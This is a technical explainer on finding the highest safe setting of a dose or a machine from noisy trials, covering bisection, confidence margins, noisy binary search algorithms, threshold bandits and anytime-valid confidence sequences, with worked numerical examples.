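# Finding the Largest Safe Action Level from Noisy Trials: Binary Search, Safety Margins and Guarantees

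## What does it mean to find the largest safe action level?

The largest safe action level is the highest setting of an adjustable quantity, such as a drug dose or a robot's speed, at which average harm stays within a fixed limit. Finding it takes experiments because nobody knows beforehand how harm depends on the setting. Each trial gives only a noisy measurement of the harm. Statisticians and computer scientists study versions of the problem under names such as dose finding, noisy binary search and safe exploration.

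Early trials of cancer drugs are the standard case. Doctors look for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose with acceptable toxicity. They cannot spread patients evenly over all the doses, because patients above the tolerated dose would suffer very high toxicity and patients far below it would get a drug that does nothing for them (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019, *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*). Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, treat a robot's speed like a dose, because lower speeds are more cautious.

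### From a safe region to a single boundary

The action level, a, is the setting of the dial, usually a number between 0 and 1 or a step on a grid. The reward, f(a), is the average benefit at that level. The harm, g(a), is the average value of whatever has to stay low; papers also call it cost, risk or toxicity. The searcher knows the harm limit, γ, from the start. The largest safe level, a*, is the highest a for which g(a) ≤ γ.

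This problem is tractable mostly because harm is assumed to be monotone, meaning it never decreases as the level goes up. If a level is safe, so is every level below it. The safe levels therefore form one unbroken range from the lowest level up to a*, and a search only has to find the top of that range. Without monotone harm, the safe levels could lie in separate ranges, and a cautious search that starts in one might never reach another. Losalka and Scarlett show that every safe point is reachable when harm is monotone and continuous in the level and the zero level is safe, a guarantee that does not hold for functions in general.

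If reward also rises with the level, a* is the best safe action, and one can find it without measuring reward. Cancer researchers have relied on this for drugs that kill cells directly, usually assuming that toxicity and efficacy both increase with dose. That assumption can fail for newer drugs that act on specific molecules. Aziz and colleagues describe cases in which efficacy levels off, for instance once the drug has saturated its targets. A dose below a* may then work just as well with less toxicity, so a* is still the largest safe dose but no longer the obvious choice.

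### A worked example without noise

Suppose the dial runs from 0 to 1, with f(a) = a, g(a) = 0.1 + 0.5a and γ = 0.4. Solving 0.1 + 0.5a = 0.4 gives a* = 0.6. The searcher knows only that harm rises with the level, that level 0 is safe and that level 1 is not.

If readings were exact, the natural method would be binary search (bisection). The searcher keeps a bracket whose lower end is safe and whose upper end is unsafe, tries the midpoint, and replaces the lower end with it if it is safe or the upper end if it is not.

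| Probe | Harm | Result | New bracket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | safe | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.475 | unsafe | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 0.4125 | unsafe | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | 0.38125 | safe | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

Four probes shrink the bracket's width from 1 to 0.0625. The sensible recommendation is its lower end, 0.5625, which is safe and gives up 0.0375 of reward compared with a*. Each probe halves the bracket, so getting within a tolerance ε of the boundary takes log₂(1/ε) probes, rounded up. That is 4 probes for a tolerance of 0.0625, 7 for 0.01 and 10 for 0.001. On a grid of n levels, the count is log₂ n. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) gives the same figure for ordinary binary search.

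Two of the four probes broke the limit because of how bisection works. The upper end of the bracket comes down only when a probe turns out to be unsafe, so bisection cannot close in on the boundary from both sides without crossing it. Crossing it is harmless when the probes are runs of a computer program, but it can injure patients in a medical trial.

### What noise does to a reading

Now suppose each reading of harm has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The level 0.625 is unsafe, with an average harm of 0.4125, but a single reading there falls below 0.4 about 45% of the time, which makes the level look safe. At 0.75, which is further from the boundary, this happens 23% of the time. Gretta and Price give the example of finding the LD50, the dose that kills half of a population, where the chance of a wrong comparison climbs steeply as the tested dose nears the true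 answer. Repeating trials and averaging them reduces these errors, but a noisy search can then need far more trials than a noise-free one.

How far to trust an average depends on the kind of noise. The usual assumption is that the noise is sub-Gaussian. In plain words, large errors are about as rare as they would be under a normal distribution, or rarer. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, defines a random quantity X with mean μ as sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

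E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(σ²λ²/2) for every real number λ,

where E denotes the average. It follows that the chance of an error of t or more is at most 2·exp(−t²/2σ²), which shrinks very fast as t grows. The parameter σ need not equal the standard deviation, though it can never be smaller. For normal noise the two coincide, so σ = 0.1 in the example.

The class includes any reading that stays within fixed bounds, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, gives the parameter σ as half the distance between those bounds. A yes-or-no outcome recorded as 0 or 1, such as whether a patient had a serious side effect, therefore qualifies with σ = 0.5. Some common distributions with heavier tails, such as the chi-squared distribution, do not qualify, and the next formula can be too optimistic for them.

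Averaging N independent readings at one level divides σ by √N. The chance that the average misses the true harm by t or more is then at most 2·exp(−Nt²/2σ²). Setting this equal to δ, the failure probability that the searcher is willing to accept, and solving for t gives the confidence half-width:

w = σ·√(2·log(2/δ)/N), with the natural logarithm.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm lies within w of the average. For σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 100, the half-width w is 0.027. For a single reading, w is 0.27, so the interval is wider than the dial's full range of harm, 0.1 to 0.6. Halving w takes four times as many trials. Raising the confidence takes fewer extra trials. At 100 trials, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 increases w only from 0.027 to 0.039. The formula holds for one level and a number of trials fixed in advance, so a search that checks many levels, or stops as soon as the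 results look good, needs a wider interval.

The half-width leads to a rule that certifies a level as safe if its estimated harm plus a safety margin m is at most γ. Suppose m = 0.027. If 100 trials at level 0.5 average 0.35, the sum is 0.377 and the level passes. If 100 trials at level 0.5625 average 0.381, the sum is 0.408 and the level fails, even though it is safe. The margin protects against certifying unsafe levels, but it also excludes some safe levels near the boundary.

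### Different goals behind the same question

"Finding the largest safe level" can mean several things, and a method that is excellent for one of them may be useless for another.

Bisection in the example gave a safe answer, meaning that the final recommendation respects the limit. A safe search must also keep every level it tries within the limit, which bisection did not do. Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, define the two requirements separately. They call an algorithm δ-safe if, with probability 1 − δ, it tries only safe levels, and δ-PAC if it returns the right answer with at least that probability. An algorithm can have either property without the other. They also note that one line of dose-finding research looks for the largest safe dose without penalizing tests of unsafe ones.

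A safe search starts from a safe seed, a level known to be safe before any trial. In the example, the seed is level 0. Level 0 is also a safe seed in *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026), because the paper's model assumes that it produces no harm. If no safe level is known in advance, the safety requirement has to be relaxed. According to *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025), methods that forbid every violation need a safe policy in advance, and the alternative is to allow violations in some rounds.

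Some definitions also allow an answer above the limit. Aziz and colleagues define the maximum tolerated dose as the one whose toxicity is closest to a target, and Gretta and Price accept an answer within the tolerance on either side. If 0.5 and 0.625 were the only levels available in the example, the closest-to-target definition would give 0.625, which is unsafe because its harm is 0.4125, just above the limit of 0.4. The definition of a* used above would give 0.5.

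Another choice is whether to count the results of the trials. A company testing a machine in a workshop may care only about the final setting. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) argues the same for fixed experimental periods, when poor results don't matter. In medicine they do matter, because every trial is someone's treatment. Regret is the total reward lost during the trials compared with playing the best safe action every time. Over T trials at levels a₁ to a_T, it is the sum of f(a*) − f(aₜ).

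Keeping regret low conflicts with getting a good final answer. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves this for bandit problems, in which someone repeatedly chooses an action and sees only its noisy outcome. The error of the final recommendation falls fastest when every action gets a fixed share of the trials. But keeping regret low requires giving inferior actions far fewer trials, with their number growing only as the logarithm of the total.

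Regret also doesn't measure safety, so it can mislead on its own. In the bisection example, the four probes lost 0.1 and 0.0375 of reward at the two safe levels but gained 0.15 and 0.025 at the unsafe ones, so total regret was −0.0375. It is negative because the search, by exceeding the limit, earned more reward than it would have by always choosing the best safe level. We therefore also need to measure the violation, which is the amount by which the harm of a chosen action exceeds γ. Here it was 0.075 at level 0.75 and 0.0125 at level 0.625, or 0.0875 in total. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) bounds regret and violation separately.

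The total should count only the excesses. If the unused room at the two safe probes could offset them, the violation would drop from 0.0875 to about 0.019 even though the trials were the same. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) describes such offsetting as "banking" low-harm rounds and using them to offset later excesses. Offsetting suits a budget, where only the sum matters, but not a dose limit that applies to each patient.

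Finally, the limit may apply to average harm or to each realised outcome. At a* = 0.6 the average harm is 0.4, so with symmetric noise half of the individual readings lie above the limit. If the noise comes from an imprecise gauge, the true harm has not exceeded the limit, but if it comes from real differences between patients, half of them have suffered more than the limit allows. Dragazis and Pacchiano therefore require each outcome to stay under the limit with a chosen probability. They argue that averages are least adequate when higher action levels also make outcomes more variable, as when moving a robot faster widens the spread of its final positions.

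### Symbols in the literature

Papers on this problem have no standard notation, and the same letter often means different things in different papers. Readers have to translate the symbols before comparing formulas across papers.

| Source | Level a | Average harm g(a) | Limit γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | a | gᵢ(a), for drug i | γ |
| Losalka and Scarlett | s | f(s, x), which is also the reward | h |
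| Dragazis and Pacchiano | α | g(α)·c(X) | τ |
| Gretta and Price | i | pᵢ | τ (a target) |
| Aziz and colleagues | k | pₖ | θ (a target) |

The letter g is the easiest to misread, because Dragazis and Pacchiano use it for a known response curve that multiplies both reward and harm, so their g(α) is not the harm at level α. They also use δ for the chance that a single outcome exceeds the limit. They write δ′ for the chance that their estimates are wrong, which is the failure probability δ in the notation above.

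## How many noisy trials does a binary search need?

Each comparison in a noisy binary search needs enough trials to show whether a level's harm is above or below the limit. Levels whose harm is closer to the limit need more trials, so most of the trials are spent on the few levels nearest the boundary. We assume for now that the searcher may try any level, safe or not.

### Repeating each comparison

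The simplest method keeps the bisection of the running example and replaces each single probe with a batch. The searcher averages the batch, compares the average with the limit and moves one end of the bracket. Call the distance between a level's average harm and the limit its gap, Δ. The average can land on the wrong side only if its error is at least Δ, so the confidence half-width w must be no larger than Δ. Setting w = Δ in the half-width formula and solving for the number of trials gives

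N = 2σ²·log(2/δ)/Δ².

With σ = 0.1 and an error probability of 0.01 for each comparison, the four probes of the example need these batches:

| Level | Harm | Gap | Trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 43 |
| 0.75 | 0.475 | 0.075 | 19 |
| 0.625 | 0.4125 | 0.0125 | 679 |
| 0.5625 | 0.38125 | 0.01875 | 302 |

The total is 1,043 trials, compared with four when readings are exact, and 94% of the 1,043 are spent on the last two levels. The chance that any of the four comparisons is wrong is at most 0.04. The formula is conservative because it covers all sub-Gaussian noise. If the noise is exactly normal, about half as many trials are enough.

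Because the batch grows as 1/Δ², later probes need far more trials. The fifth probe would fall at 0.59375, where the gap is about 0.003, and would need 10,851 trials. The seventh, at 0.6015625, would need about 174,000. Getting within 0.01 of the boundary took seven exact readings, but it takes about 190,000 noisy trials. If a probe fell exactly on 0.6, the gap would be zero and no number of trials would settle the comparison, since the average would be as likely to land above the limit as below it.

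A longer search also needs more confidence in each comparison. Bisection on n levels makes about log₂ n comparisons, so each may fail with probability at most δ/log₂ n if the total failure probability is to stay at δ. The batch size then grows with log(log₂ n/δ). This factor increases very slowly with n, but much of the theory of noisy binary search is about removing it.

### Tolerances and stopping tests

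Setting a tolerance limits the number of trials needed. If the searcher accepts either verdict on any level whose harm is within ε = 0.005 of the limit, each batch needs at most 4,239 trials, and seven probes need at most 29,673. If every comparison outside the tolerance is correct, the lower end of the final bracket is at most 0.61 and the upper end is at least 0.59. The lower end may therefore be slightly unsafe, so a search for a safe answer also needs a margin.

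Running the full 4,239 trials at every level would be wasteful, since 19 are enough at level 0.75. The searcher does not know the gaps in advance, but it can check the average after every trial and stop as soon as the confidence interval excludes the limit. Repeated checks require a wider interval. One simple scheme allows an error probability of δ/(N(N + 1)) at the check after trial N, and these probabilities add up to δ. In the example, this scheme raises the typical batch from 43 trials to about 120 at level 0.5, and from 679 to about 2,700 at level 0.625. Better-designed stopping rules need fewer trials.

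Yu, Banerjee and Ritov (2025), in *The Root Finding Problem Revisited*, build a full search on this idea and call it sequential-test bisection. At each midpoint, the searcher adds up the readings' signed differences from the limit until the sum crosses an upper or lower boundary, then keeps the corresponding half of the bracket. The allowed chance of error shrinks exponentially from one stage to the next, so the chance of ever choosing the wrong half stays small however long the search runs. The test eventually stops at any level with a nonzero gap. If the gap is exactly zero, the test may run forever, so in practice it needs a trial budget or a tolerance to end it.

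Such a search closes in faster when harm crosses the limit more steeply. Suppose that at distance d from the boundary the gap is about d^κ, where κ is 1 for a straight-line crossing and larger for a flatter one. By the 1/Δ² rule, telling such a level apart from the boundary takes about 1/d^(2κ) trials, so the error remaining after n trials is about n^(−1/(2κ)). Yu and colleagues prove that their method achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors without knowing κ, and that no method can do better in general. Halving the error takes four times as many trials for a straight-line crossing and 64 times as many for a crossing as flat as a cubic curve (κ = 3). If harm jumps across the limit, every gap is large and the error falls faster than any power of n.

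### The sorted-coin model

The earliest theory assumed there were no small gaps. In 1963 Michael Horstein devised a scheme for sending a message over a noisy channel with feedback, which amounts to a binary search with unreliable answers. Burnashev and Zigangirov analysed the search problem itself in 1974, assuming that every answer is wrong with the same probability, ½ − ε, wherever the searcher asks. That assumption does not fit a dose search, where wrong answers become more common near the boundary. *The Influence of Shape Constraints on the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (2020) makes the same objection to later fixed-noise methods.

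Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg dropped the assumption in 2007. Their model has n coins in a row, and coin i lands heads with an unknown probability pᵢ. The searcher knows only that these probabilities never decrease along the row, and must find where they cross a target τ. In a drug trial, the coins are doses, heads is a serious side effect and τ is the harm limit.

The answer is a pair of neighbouring coins, i and i + 1. The pair is good if the range from pᵢ to pᵢ₊₁ overlaps the window from τ − ε to τ + ε. For example, if the target τ is 0.3 and the tolerance ε is 0.05, the window runs from 0.25 to 0.35. If four coins have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.28 and 0.6, the pairs (0.2, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.6) are good, but (0.1, 0.2) is not. Several pairs can be good at once, so the searcher never has to tell apart coins that are almost identical.

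Repetition also works in this model and takes on the order of (1/ε²)·log n·log(log n/δ) flips. For a fixed failure probability, Karp and Kleinberg removed the log log n factor with two algorithms that need on the order of (log n)/ε² flips. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

### How Gretta and Price's algorithm works

The constant factor matters a great deal, and Gretta and Price set out to improve it. Their algorithm keeps a weight on each pair of neighbouring coins that represents how plausible it is that the crossing lies between them.

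1. Give all n − 1 pairs equal weight.
2. Find the pair at which the weights, added up from the left, reach one half. Flip whichever of its two coins is nearer to that midpoint. For targets other than ½ the best point differs slightly from one half. For τ = 0.3 and ε = 0.05 it is 0.492.
3. Update the weights. Heads suggests that the crossing lies further left, at lower coins. If the target is ½, heads multiplies the weights on the left by 1 + 2ε and those on the right by 1 − 2ε, and tails does the opposite.
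4. Write down the pair, and go back to step 2 until the planned number of flips is used up.
5. Sort the list of visited pairs and pick entries from it at even spacing. This gives a short list of candidates.
6. Search the short list in the same way to cut it to a handful, then flip the coins of the remaining candidates often enough to check them directly.

For targets other than ½, heads and tails carry different amounts of information. With τ = 0.3 and ε = 0.05, heads multiplies the weights on the left by 1.17 and those on the right by 0.84. Tails is more common and changes the weights less, multiplying them by 0.93 on the left and 1.07 on the right.

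Steps 1 to 4 are ordinary Bayesian updating under the simplifying assumption that every coin has probability exactly τ − ε or τ + ε. If that were true, one pair would end up with more weight than all the others together, and the search could stop there. Real coins may have probabilities closer to τ. If many are within 0.6ε of it, for instance, the search keeps moving among them and no single pair builds up enough weight. The last two steps deal with this.

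The proof uses the base-2 logarithm of the weight on the pair that straddles the target. This logarithm starts at −log₂(n − 1) and cannot exceed 0. Each visit to a bad pair raises it by at least some amount C on average, while a visit to a good pair lowers it by at most 5C on average. If nearly all the visits were to bad pairs, the logarithm would exceed 0 after about (log₂ n)/C flips, which is impossible. So by then a certain share of the visits must have been to good pairs. Good pairs are adjacent, so they form an unbroken run in the sorted list, and evenly spaced picks must hit that run. The argument works for any non-decreasing probabilities, so the guarantee does not depend on the assumption behind the weights.

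### The theorem and the lower bound

Gretta and Price prove that their algorithm finds a good pair with probability at least 1 − δ, using at most

(1/C)·(log₂ n + O(log^(2/3) n · log^(1/3)(1/δ) + log(1/δ)))

flips, provided that ε is less than half of both τ and 1 − τ. The O(...) hides constant factors. In Karp and Kleinberg's bound, log(1/δ) multiplies log n. Here it appears mostly in added terms, so high confidence is much cheaper.

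The quantity C comes from information theory. Imagine that someone who knows the right pair has to communicate it through coin flips, and can only choose between a coin with heads probability τ − ε and one with τ + ε. C is the channel capacity, the largest number of bits that one flip can carry on average:

C = max over q of H((1 − q)(τ − ε) + q(τ + ε)) − (1 − q)·H(τ − ε) − q·H(τ + ε).

Here q is the share of flips that use the higher coin, and H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin with heads probability p. For small ε, C is close to ε²/(2τ(1 − τ)·log 2). Identifying one pair out of n − 1 takes about log₂ n bits, so the search needs about (log₂ n)/C flips.

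The same reasoning gives a lower bound. If every coin has probability exactly τ − ε or τ + ε, any algorithm that succeeds with probability 1 − δ needs at least (1 − δ)·(log₂(n − 2) − 1)/C flips on average. For large n and small δ, this bound nearly matches the theorem's leading term.

With a target side-effect rate of 0.3, ε = 0.05, n = 1,000 doses and δ = 0.05, C is about 0.0086 bits, so one bit of information takes about 116 flips, with one patient per flip. Telling 1,000 doses apart takes about 10 bits, so the leading term is about 1,160 flips. No algorithm can average much below 1,000 flips in the worst case. For repetition, Gretta and Price's leading term is 2τ(1 − τ)/ε²·log n·log(log₂ n/δ), or about 6,150 flips. If anything, this is too low, since ten comparisons at about 890 flips each come to 8,900.

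The figure of 1,160 for the new algorithm is also too low, because it leaves out the smaller terms. Here the expression inside the O(...) is about 8.2 before its unknown constants, compared with 10 for log₂ n, so these terms could easily double the total.

### Results in practice

Gretta and Price also ran simulations with ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.15. They used four kinds of problem, including one with a target of ¾ and one in which the probabilities rise gradually through the window. To find how many flips each algorithm needed, they ran their own search on the algorithms, treating each possible budget of flips as a coin and a successful run as heads.

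Their algorithm used fewer flips than repetition once n exceeded about 1,000, and 2.3 times fewer at n = 10⁹. The two leading terms predict a factor of about 5.3 there, so more than half of the theoretical gain disappears in practice. This is partly because work on the short list, which the theory counts as a smaller term, took 28% of the flips. Few dose trials have close to 1,000 levels, and repetition is a reasonable choice for a dial with a few dozen settings.

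Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms did worse than repetition. They save a factor of log log₂ n, which is only 3.4 at n = 10⁹, but Gretta and Price estimate that, even after tuning, one loses a constant factor of about 31 and the other about 2,000. The better one would need fewer flips than repetition only when n is larger than about 10^(10^11). In the simulations with 1,000 coins, the worse one needed more than 2.9 million flips, while the other methods needed fewer than 6,000.

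The better algorithm needs so many extra flips because its weight updates are too small. It multiplies the weights by about 1 ± 0.6ε after each flip, where the Bayesian rule uses 1 ± 2ε. The small steps guarantee that either the last pair visited or the median one is good, which makes the proof simple. Gretta and Price take full steps and do extra work at the end to get the guarantee.

Their method does not adapt to easy problems. If every coin were far from the target, a good search could finish much sooner than one designed for gaps of ε, but theirs would use nearly as many flips as it does when the gaps are ε. They leave this as an open problem. Sequential-test bisection does adapt, but its guarantees hold only up to logarithmic factors, which Gretta and Price worked to remove.

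### Using the full reading

Many trials return a number, such as a blood concentration or a stopping distance, rather than a yes-or-no answer like a coin flip. The easiest way to apply the coin algorithms to these trials is to record only whether each reading exceeds the limit. Steinke and Steinke (2025) do this in *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics*, after adding normal noise to the readings for privacy. They point out that the conversion loses information and leave a noisy binary search that uses the full values to future work.

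In the running example, at level 0.625, about 45% of single readings look safe. Reaching an error probability of 0.01 there takes 679 full readings, or 1,071 yes-or-no answers by the same formula with σ = 0.5. The conversion also changes the target slightly, from the level where the average reading meets the limit to the level where the median reading does. The two levels are the same for symmetric noise but may differ for skewed noise.

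*Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback* (2026) studies a setting where the searcher cannot see the readings themselves, and each trial reveals only whether the reading was below a chosen threshold. It uses Gretta and Price's algorithm to find the median of the readings, treating each possible threshold as a coin.

When full readings are available, the classical alternative to bisection is the Robbins–Monro procedure of 1951. After trial n, the searcher lowers the level by (c/n)·(reading − γ), where c is a constant. A reading above the limit γ moves the level down and a reading below it moves the level up, in proportion to the reading's distance from the limit. Choosing c is difficult because, as Yu and colleagues explain, c times the slope of the harm curve has to exceed ½, and the searcher does not know the slope. In the running example the slope is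 0.5, so c must be greater than 1. With c = 0.2, the error could shrink as slowly as n^(−0.1), and at that rate making it ten times smaller would take ten billion times as many trials.

A later refinement uses larger steps and reports the average of all the levels visited. If the harm curve crosses the limit with any positive slope β, the standard deviation of the error is about σ/(β√n) when n is large. In the example this is 0.2/√n, or about 0.006 after 1,043 trials, whereas bisection with the same number of trials leaves a bracket 0.0625 wide. Bisection does worse because it uses each batch to answer one yes-or-no question and then discards the data.

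However, the averaging method relies on the positive slope. At a flat crossing, its best step size depends on how flat the curve is, which the searcher does not know. Yu and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches. For crossings with a positive slope, they choose levels by a randomized form of bisection and fit a straight line to all the readings. They prove that this reaches the smallest possible variance for large n. Their basic bisection doesn't need the slope assumption and also gives a confidence interval for the boundary that is valid throughout the search. They add that staying at one level for a whole batch is often easier than moving after every trial, because changing a dose or reconfiguring a machine takes effort.

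### What monotonicity is worth

All these searches assume that harm rises with the level. Research on threshold bandits measures how many trials that assumption saves. A threshold bandit problem has K levels, each trial gives a noisy reading at one of them, and the searcher wants to know how each level's average reading compares with a known threshold.

*Thresholding Bandit for Dose-ranging* (Garivier, Ménard and Rossi, 2017) studies how to find the dose whose average toxicity is closest to a target. It proves that any method with failure probability at most δ needs, on average, at least T*·log(1/δ) trials when δ is small. The constant T* depends on the doses' average toxicities. It is determined by how quickly trials could rule out the hardest alternative to exclude, where an alternative is any set of averages that would make a different dose the right answer. Knowing that average toxicity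 rises with dose helps because it eliminates many of these alternatives.

Without monotonicity, the searcher has to rule out every other dose separately, but with it, the best plan as δ becomes small puts all its trials on the right dose and its two neighbours. Garivier and colleagues simulated six doses with averages 0.5, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 5, a target of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and δ = 0.1. Their algorithm needed 4,119 trials on average without assuming monotonicity and 611 when assuming it. Most of the difference comes from the four doses with averages from 1.1 to 1.4, because a searcher who knows their order doesn't need to show that 1.1 is closer to the target than 1.2.

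With three doses averaging 1, 2 and 2.5 and a target of 1.55, the assumption only reduced the number of trials from 3,098 to 3,072. The hard part here is deciding whether 1 or 2 is closer to the target, and knowing their order doesn't help with that.

Garivier and colleagues also solve the version that matches a*, the highest level below the limit. This turns out to be easier, and the constant has an exact formula. Allowing for noise of size σ, it is

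T* = 2σ²/Δ₁² + 2σ²/Δ₂²,

where Δ₁ is the gap of the right level and Δ₂ is the gap of the next level up. No other level appears. In the running example with a grid of step 0.0625, those two levels are 0.5625 and 0.625, and T* is about 185. For δ = 0.04, the precise form of the bound requires about 540 trials on average. The best plan gives 31% of them to 0.5625 and 69% to 0.625, the same proportions as in the last two batches of the bisection. More than two thirds of the trials therefore take place at an unsafe level, simply because its harm is closer to the limit.

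These results apply only to very small δ, and Garivier and colleagues expect the number of doses to matter again at ordinary confidence levels. The results also require a unique answer with a nonzero gap. If a level is exactly at the limit, T* is infinite, which is the same problem as with the probe at 0.6. Garivier and colleagues suggest adding a tolerance but leave the analysis to later work.

Often the number of trials is fixed in advance, and the question becomes how likely the result is to be wrong. *Problem Dependent View on Structured Thresholding Bandit Problems* (Cheshire, Ménard and Carpentier, 2021) studies this question when T trials are used to sort all K levels into those above and below the threshold. If the averages are monotone, the best possible error probability is, up to constants, exp(−T·Δ²/σ²), where Δ is now the smallest gap of any level. Once T is large enough, the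 number of levels makes no difference. Without monotonicity, the sum of 1/Δ² over all levels replaces the 1/Δ² of the smallest gap.

How much this saves depends on the shape of the harm curve. The running example has 17 levels on a grid of step 0.0625. The sum of 1/Δ² over these levels is only 1.7 times its largest term, because harm rises steadily and the levels with harm far from the limit are easy to classify. If the curve were nearly flat, with harm at all 17 levels 0.0125 away from the limit, the ratio would be 17. So knowing the order helps most when many levels have harm close to the limit.

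A trial may also have no separate testing phase, so that every choice counts. Varude, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold-Based Optimal Arm Selection in Monotonic Bandits*, define regret for this case as the total distance between the averages of the levels tried and the average of the right level. For a searcher who wants the highest level below the limit, they prove that regret must grow at least as fast as

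(p₂ − p₁)/I(p₂, τ) · log T,

where p₁ is the harm rate of the right level, p₂ is that of the next level up, and T is the number of rounds. The function I(p₂, τ) = p₂·log(p₂/τ) + (1 − p₂)·log((1 − p₂)/(1 − τ)) measures how easily yes-or-no outcomes at rate p₂ can be told apart from outcomes at rate τ. As in the exact formula for T*, levels further from the limit play no part.

The bound implies repeated unsafe trials. With a limit of 0.3 and neighbouring levels at 0.25 and 0.35, any method that does well on all such problems must try the unsafe level about 173·log T times in the long run, which would be roughly 1,600 times over 10,000 rounds. The method has to keep checking that the next level up is really too high, because otherwise it might leave a safe and better level unused.

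Varude and colleagues propose simple algorithms that keep a candidate level and move it up or down based on confidence bounds at that level or its neighbour. They have not proved that the algorithms' regret reaches the lower bounds, but it approached them in simulations with ten levels and a million rounds, averaged over 30 runs.

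## How large must the safety margin be?

The margin must cover how far a harm estimate could plausibly fall below the true harm. For a single planned test, that distance is the confidence half-width w. A search that runs many tests needs either a wider margin or a strict order for the tests.

### Deriving the margin

An unsafe level can look safe only if its estimated harm comes out too low. The margin can therefore use a one-sided bound, which has log(1/δ) where the two-sided formula has log(2/δ):

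w = σ·√(2·log(1/δ)/N).

Suppose the certification rule uses this w as its margin. An unsafe level has true harm above γ, so it passes only if its estimate is more than w below its true harm. The probability of this is at most exp(−Nw²/2σ²), which equals δ for this choice of w.

By the same reasoning, a level whose harm is at most γ − 2w is likely to pass. It fails only if its estimate is more than w too high, which also has probability at most δ. Levels with harm between γ − 2w and γ are safe but may fail. If harm rises with slope β near the limit, these levels extend 2w/β below a*, and the search is unlikely to end further below a* than that.

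In the running example β is 0.5 and σ is 0.1. With δ = 0.01, the rule gives:

| Trials at the level | w | Levels likely to pass | Most likely to be lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.030 | up to 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 0.015 | up to 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 1,600 | 0.008 | up to 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | up to 0.59 | 0.01 |

These figures are cautious if the noise is exactly normal. A level right at the limit would then pass after 100 trials about 0.12% of the time instead of 1%, and a margin of 0.023 would be enough.

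For yes-or-no outcomes, the general formula can be far too cautious. Suppose at most 5% of patients may have a serious side effect, and 100 patients take a dose. With σ = 0.5 the margin is 0.15, so the dose fails even if no patient has a side effect. Yet if the true rate were above 5%, the chance of seeing no side effects in 100 patients would be below 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An exact binomial calculation therefore certifies the dose after 100 patients without a side effect, whereas the general formula requires 922. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026), a monograph on choosing the settings of trained AI models, describes exact binomial calculations as a more powerful option for such outcomes.

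### Why repeated tests need more

The 1% error probability applies to a single test. Suppose a searcher tests 20 levels just above the limit, each with its own batch of trials, and recommends the highest level that passes. If each has a 1% chance of passing, at least one will pass 18% of the time, and the searcher will then recommend an unsafe level. In the running example, harm rises steeply enough that this hardly matters, but the searcher doesn't know that in advance.

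Checking one level repeatedly has the same effect. Suppose the searcher recalculates w after every trial and stops as soon as the level passes. A level slightly above the limit then has another chance to pass with each trial, and its probability of eventually passing approaches 1 as the level approaches the limit. Farzaneh and Simeone equate this with p-hacking, which means collecting data until a result looks significant.

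### Dividing the error probability

The simplest remedy is to give each of K planned tests an error probability of δ/K, as in the comparisons of noisy bisection. This is the Bonferroni correction. It relies on the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances. For 17 levels with 100 trials each, the margin grows only from 0.030 to 0.039. For 1,000 levels it is 0.048.

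If the number of tests is unknown, the shares can shrink from step to step, as they did for the repeated checks in bisection. A share of 6δ/(π²k²) for step k again gives a total of δ. With these shares and 100 trials per step, the margin is 0.032 at step 1, 0.044 at step 10 and 0.054 at step 100.

This also works for levels chosen from earlier data, provided that each step uses fresh trials. The searcher picks the level before the new batch begins, so the formula for w holds for that batch. The correction then depends on the number of steps taken, not on the number of levels available.

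### Margins that hold at every time

A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals that all hold at once, with total failure probability δ, no matter when the searcher looks or stops. One way to build a one-sided version is to imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that a level is safe. After each reading z, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

exp(η·(γ − z) − η²σ²/2),

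where η is the size of the bet. Readings well below the limit increase the wealth and readings above it reduce it. If the level is unsafe, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the gambler cannot expect to profit. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) compares this to testing a roulette wheel: if a player can make money on average, the wheel is not fair.

Ville's inequality guarantees that if the level is unsafe, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 0.01, the searcher can certify the level as soon as the wealth reaches 100. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) explains that this guarantee holds however often the searcher checks, whereas an ordinary p-value needs a sample size fixed in advance.

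Taking logarithms turns the betting rule back into a margin. After n trials, the average must be below γ by at least

log(1/δ)/(ηn) + ησ²/2.

A bet of η = 3.03 suits a search that expects to need about 100 trials:

| Trials | Margin for one planned check | Margin valid at every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.061 | 0.076 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 400 | 0.015 | 0.019 |

Protection against repeated checks does not widen the margin at 100 trials, but widens it by 25% at both 25 trials and 400 trials. With this fixed bet, the margin never falls below 0.015. To let it shrink to zero, the searcher can average over bets of several sizes or adjust the bet as data come in. Farzaneh and Simeone describe both methods.

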